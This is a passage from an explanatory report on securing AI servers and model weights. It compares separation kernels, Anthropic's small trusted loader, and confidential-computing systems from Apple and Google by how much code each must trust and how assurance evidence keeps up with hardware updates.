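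Timing a requirement is harder because of a deadlock described in a panel abstract from the seL4 Summit: authorities won't require formal verification until the technology is mature, investors won't pay to mature it until there is a market, and the market won't develop until authorities require it. Karger and his colleagues ran into much the same problem with their EAL7 smart card. A legislature could break the deadlock by setting a requirement now with a deadline several years away, which would give chip makers time to change their designs and vendors a reason to start. But the Orange Book also set requirements in the expectation that products would follow, and few did. Legislators would need some evidence that a verified host could run the accelerators, drivers and constantly changing software that AI developers use.

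## Whether such systems fit the machines AI developers run

A separation kernel could probably run the software on an AI server, since that software runs on Linux and a partition can hold an unmodified copy of it. Keeping the evidence for the kernel's security current would be much harder, because accelerator makers now release a new generation about once a year, while a deep evaluation of one kernel on one machine has taken more than three years. The isolation that AI developers have announced so far relies mostly on features built into chips, with a few small trusted programs on top.

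### The layers of an AI server

Training servers and inference servers (which run a finished model for its users) have similar software.

| Part | What it does | Rough size | New versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Controls the host's memory, files and devices | 40 million lines | Every 9 or 10 weeks |
| Accelerator driver | Gives programs access to the accelerators | About a million lines for the part Nvidia published in 2022 | Fixes about every 3 months |
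| Accelerator firmware | Runs the controllers inside the chip | Source unpublished | Usually with the driver |
| Communication library, such as Nvidia's NCCL | Moves data between accelerators | Much smaller than the driver | Several times a year |
| Framework, such as PyTorch | Turns a model into operations for the accelerators | Over a million lines | Every 2 or 3 months |
| Scheduler, such as Kubernetes | Assigns jobs to servers | Over a million lines | 3 times a year |

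The sizes are rough counts of public source code, and a server uses only a fraction of Linux's drivers. But even a tenth of the Linux kernel would be about 35 times the size of LOCK's TCB.

Most of these layers can access the weights. When a server starts a model, the framework reads the weights from storage into the host's memory, and the driver copies them to the accelerators. An attacker who controls Linux, the driver or the framework on an ordinary host can therefore read them. The scheduler doesn't need access to the weights, but it decides which programs run on the machines that hold them.

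Network cards on these servers often read an accelerator's memory directly, because copying everything through the main processor would slow training. The designers of the Malvern kernel banned this kind of direct access, but an AI developer couldn't. The evidence for a kernel would therefore have to cover the hardware that limits each card's access, and probably also the cards' firmware.

### Three years of evaluation and yearly hardware

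INTEGRITY-178B's first evaluation took three years and five months, even though Green Hills Software (2005) had announced that it would begin immediately and use existing software and artifacts. A lot would change during an equally long evaluation of an AI host.

| What changes | Typical interval | Changes during the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator generation | 1 year | 3 |
| Scheduler | 4 months | 10 |
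| Accelerator driver | 3 months | 13 |
| Linux kernel | 9 or 10 weeks | About 18 |
| Leading AI model | 7 weeks | About 25 |

Nvidia used to release a new accelerator generation about every two years, but said in 2024 that it would move to a yearly schedule. If a developer uses each accelerator for five years and evaluators start on the day it goes on sale, the chip would be certified for the last 19 months, or about a third of its working life. Evaluators would need to run three or four evaluations at once to cover every generation.

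If evaluation took six months, new hardware every year would be manageable, and proofs that took less work might help shorten the wait. But a six-month evaluation still wouldn't keep up with driver fixes every three months if the certificate covered the driver.

The last row of the table matters the least, although it looks the most dramatic. In a 2026 analysis of GPT-4's unusually long lead on its capabilities index, the research institute Epoch AI found that the median model has held first place for only about seven weeks. But a model's weights are data to the host, so replacing one model with another of the same design means loading a different file. Like opening a new document, this doesn't require a new evaluation.

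New models often need new routines for the accelerators or new ways to divide work among them. These software changes mainly affect the framework and the communication library. A developer who keeps both layers out of the trusted computing base (TCB) can change models every week without revising the assurance evidence, but still needs new evidence when the accelerators change.

### How much of the host to separate

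A developer could put the whole host on a separation kernel, protect one small component, or rely on isolation provided by a cloud or chip vendor.

| Scope | What the developer has to trust | What needs a new evaluation after an update | Closest earlier product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole host | The kernel, its configuration, the hardware and its firmware, and any software that can send weights out | The kernel's evidence, when hardware or firmware changes | Windows on INTEGRITY |
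| Small component | The component, whatever isolates it, the accelerator, and the servers that release keys and approve programs | The component, when its code or the accelerator changes | The Turnstile guard |
| Vendor's isolation | The vendor's chips and firmware, and all software inside the protected area | The vendor's part, by the vendor; the developer's software, by the developer | NetTop |

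The whole-host option has many layers, but Linux, the driver and the framework can all run inside a partition, so updating them doesn't change the separation kernel or invalidate its proof. Only new hardware and firmware change the kernel or invalidate the proof.

One partition has to hold the weights together with Linux, the driver and the framework. An attacker who takes over that copy of Linux can read the weights and send them through any channel the partition has. The developer therefore needs a guard between that partition and the network, as in the supply-order device. A guard suits inference because answers are short.

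The slow link that would stretch a theft of the weights over a year carries only 63,000 bytes a second. That is too slow for the links between training servers, whose network cards commonly carry 400 gigabits, or 50 billion bytes, a second. The developer therefore has to put the slow link at the edge of the whole cluster, which effectively makes the servers inside it one large partition. A separation kernel on each server would then add fairly little protection against theft of the weights.

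Machines that run code written by AI agents fit a separation kernel better. The agent's model can run on accelerators elsewhere, so these machines often don't need an accelerator, the driver or the communication library. They only have to run Linux programs and isolate each agent's work from everything else. SYSGO's EAL5+ certificate for PikeOS already covers x86-64 processors, the kind in most ordinary servers.

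### Anthropic's small loader

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design that leaves most of the inference server untrusted. A small program called a loader runs in its own virtual machine and is the only software on the server that can decrypt the weights:

1. As the loader's machine starts, a security chip measures each stage of the software and signs a report.
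2. A keyserver compares the report with the approved version and releases the key only if they match.
3. The loader decrypts the weights and sends them to the accelerator.
4. The untrusted server sends the loader encrypted requests and the programs that process them. The loader accepts only programs that a protected build server has signed, after several engineers have reviewed the code.
5. The loader runs the programs on the accelerator, encrypts the results and returns them.

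The rest of the server can change as often as the developer likes. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Anthropic and Irregular (then called Pattern Labs), recommends making the loader independent of any particular model, so that the same loader can serve many models and seldom needs changing, even though the leading models turn over every seven weeks.

The accelerator is a bigger problem for the loader, which has to operate the chip, so at least part of the driver probably has to run on the trusted side. Anthropic doesn't give the loader's size. If the loader needed all of Nvidia's published driver code, it would be several times larger than LOCK's TCB, and a new accelerator would require rechecking much of that code.

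The loader resembles Turnstile, which also left ordinary Linux computers outside its trusted part. But Turnstile's guard ran on a separate, NSA-certified processor, while Anthropic's loader shares a machine with untrusted software, and a hypervisor keeps them apart. Anthropic says it will rely on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the building, because the features for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator aren't well established yet.

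The keyserver needs the same care as the loader. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a developer that keeps its encrypted weights and key service in one cloud account. An attacker who takes over an administrator's login can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without attacking the loader. A separate key service avoids this, but the developer then has to build it securely. In their white paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND as requiring the keys to stay in a protected environment at SL4 and SL5.

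Customers and suppliers can check the loader in ways that evaluators of the 1980s would have recognized. One party publishes the source code for everyone to audit. If the build process is fully reproducible, another party can compile the same source and compare the result with the loader in use, much as A1 customers could check their copy against the master. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise removing as much third-party code as possible from the loader, since a flaw in that code could expose the weights.

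### Plain weights outside the trusted component

A critic could argue that a small component protects very little while millions of lines of other software still handle the unencrypted weights. If a secure module protects the key but then releases it to an ordinary Linux server, an attacker only has to wait for Linux to decrypt the weights, so even a correct proof about the module would do almost nothing to protect them.

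The critic is right about that arrangement, but a developer can avoid it by moving the decrypted weights as well as the key. In Anthropic's design, the Linux server never receives the decrypted weights. An attacker who controls it can send requests and approved programs to the loader, but can't request the memory that holds the weights.

Some machine still has to hold the data unencrypted. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), a review of Google's AI service by NCC Group, a security firm Google hired, explains that methods for computing on encrypted data can handle only simple tasks, and that AI inference is millions to billions of times more demanding. The maker of the accelerator could therefore always build in a way to extract the data, so its customers have to trust it.

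The attacker can also target the programs the loader accepts. An attacker who broke into the build server or got a harmful change past the reviewers could produce a signed program that returns the weights as if they were an answer. The build server and the review process are therefore part of the TCB, although they are on other machines.

A limit on outgoing data works even if the attacker succeeds at this, because it applies whichever program holds the unencrypted weights. Anthropic suggests it might add such a limit around the servers that hold them, beyond the limits it introduced in 2025. But the limit doesn't protect the keys, which matter more because the white paper allows developers to store the encrypted weights with less protection.

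The loader and the limit together are a good answer to the critic for inference. Neither helps as much with training, where the weights change constantly and researchers need to inspect and modify them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave training out of their design, but suggest that a developer could either harden the training servers and destroy the unencrypted weights afterwards, or train in a protected environment. Until developers can train in a protected environment on a large cluster, the critic's argument still applies to training machines.

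### Isolation from a cloud or chip vendor

Intel and AMD now sell server processors that can run a whole virtual machine in encrypted memory, which the hypervisor can't read. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a paper from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, notes that older protected environments had little memory and needed purpose-built software. A confidential virtual machine runs ordinary applications, so a developer doesn't face the shortage of software that hurt LOCK and SCOMP.

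Some AI developers already sell services that run their models in confidential virtual machines. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes one in which Intel's attestation service checks the machine's report, and the customer can see the result before sending any data.

Combining the parts into a complete AI service took longer. Stanford researchers who wanted to protect a conversation all the way from a laptop to an Nvidia H100 accelerator had to write the code themselves, because nobody offered it ready-made (Hazy Research, *Mind the Trust Gap*, 2025). *OpenPcc* (2026) described an open system for serving models confidentially on widely available hardware, and named Anthropic's design among earlier attempts.

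How much the developer has to trust depends on where the weights are decrypted. If the accelerator has its own key, the host only passes along data it can't read, and the host's software can stay outside the trusted computing base. If the host has to decrypt the weights first, the protected area extends to the host. The simplest version protects an entire virtual machine, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this exposes the machine's operating system and services to attack. Encrypted memory keeps out the cloud provider's staff and other customers, but it doesn't stop an attacker who gets in through a flaw in the protected software.

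NetTop is therefore the closest comparison. Both offer familiar software and moderate assurance, and depend on a large commercial product that the buyer can't fully analyze. The chip vendor's isolation is probably stronger, since a flaw in the host's Linux no longer exposes everything. But the buyer depends heavily on the vendor. A commenter quoted by InfoQ (2025) pointed out that the manufacturer holds the keys behind the hardware and could share access if a government compelled it to.

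Updates are much quicker than under the SKPP. When the developer changes the protected software, the machine's report changes, and the developer adds the new version to the approved list. Nobody has to examine the software first, so the report isn't evidence that the software is secure. A vendor can choose to provide such evidence, as Amazon did by formally verifying its Nitro component.

### What Apple and Google let outsiders check

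Apple has run some of its AI features on a system called Private Cloud Compute since 2024, at first only on its own chips in its own data centers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires that staff have no special access that could bypass the privacy protections, even to fix a serious outage. Apple announced on 8 June 2026 that it was extending the system to Google's cloud, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026).

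The new version uses Nvidia's accelerators, Intel's encrypted virtual machines and a Google security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* counts every component as part of the TCB, from the firmware through the operating systems to the applications. That is far too much for anyone to analyze completely, so Apple adds other protections:

- A permanent ledger lists all the Google hardware in the system, which makes it harder to slip in a tampered machine.
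- Where a compromised component could leak user data, security chips from at least two independent vendors have to vouch for the software.
- A separate confidential virtual machine holds the keys and receives no input from outside.

The last of these is a small separated component inside the vendor's isolation, so a developer can combine the two options. Apple claims to be the first to build such features into a complete service at global scale, though Google had published a similar design seven months earlier.

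Apple publishes the compiled software for its own servers, and its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders run and modify that software on a Mac. Apple promised the same openness for the version on Google's cloud. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple built open-source host software for that version, so outsiders can also read the source code of that layer.

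Outside research has already found at least one serious flaw, a bug that let software reach files outside its intended folder. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the researcher who found it earned $150,000. This common kind of programming mistake shows the risk of trusting so much code. The discovery also shows that researchers can usefully examine the published software, whereas few outsiders can get INTEGRITY-178.

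Apple also commissions independent audits and publishes a report every quarter. The audits cover only how Apple installs and checks its server hardware, and Apple states that the auditor gives no opinion on the AI services.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system built around the company's own accelerators. Nobody can open a command line on these machines, and data can't leave through logs or crash reports unless a policy specifically allows it. Google expects to update the software often. It publishes a digital fingerprint of each server program before it handles any requests, so outsiders can later tell whether Google ran an unlisted version.

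NCC Group spent 100 person-days examining Google's system, including 15 on the public summary. NSA analysts had spent about 350 attacking NetTop, a much smaller system, so Google's got about a quarter as much outside examination. The auditors excluded the AMD technology that isolates the ordinary processors from their review. They found several flaws, including a timing leak that could reveal which user sent a request, which they considered hard to exploit.

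Anderson and colleagues concluded that the design strongly protects against a dishonest employee, but that Google as a whole could still get at the data. One reason is that Borg Prime, the central program that schedules work on Google's network, also decides which servers are genuine. Google could use it to approve a modified server that copied users' data. The scheduler therefore belongs to the TCB, much like the print spooler on a multilevel system.

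| System | Isolation | Published evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute on Apple's chips | Apple's own hardware and software | Compiled software, research tools, quarterly audits | The audits exclude the AI service |
| Private Cloud Compute on Google's cloud | Intel, Nvidia and Google hardware | Open-source host software; compiled software promised | Apple planned to phase the protections in over the summer of 2026 |
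| Private AI Compute | AMD hardware and Google's accelerators | Program fingerprints and a summary of the audit | AMD's isolation was outside the audit |
| Anthropic's confidential inference | A small loader and a keyserver | A design and a white paper | No published code or audit |

None of the three companies appears to have published a formal proof or a Common Criteria certificate for its system. Anthropic has published the least evidence, but it described its work in 2025 as an early sketch and said it was still building its own version.

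Apple and Google also designed their systems mainly to protect users' data, which is probably why they publish so much. A phone owner can't see what happens to a private message in a data center, so the company has to give outsiders some reason to trust it. A developer protecting its own weights mainly has to convince itself that the protection works, and it may prefer not to show attackers how.

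The same isolation can protect both the model weights and the user's request, since the same accelerator processes them. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* makes this argument and gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI cloud services by mid-2027. If they do, customers who care about privacy could pay for much of the isolation that also protects the weights.
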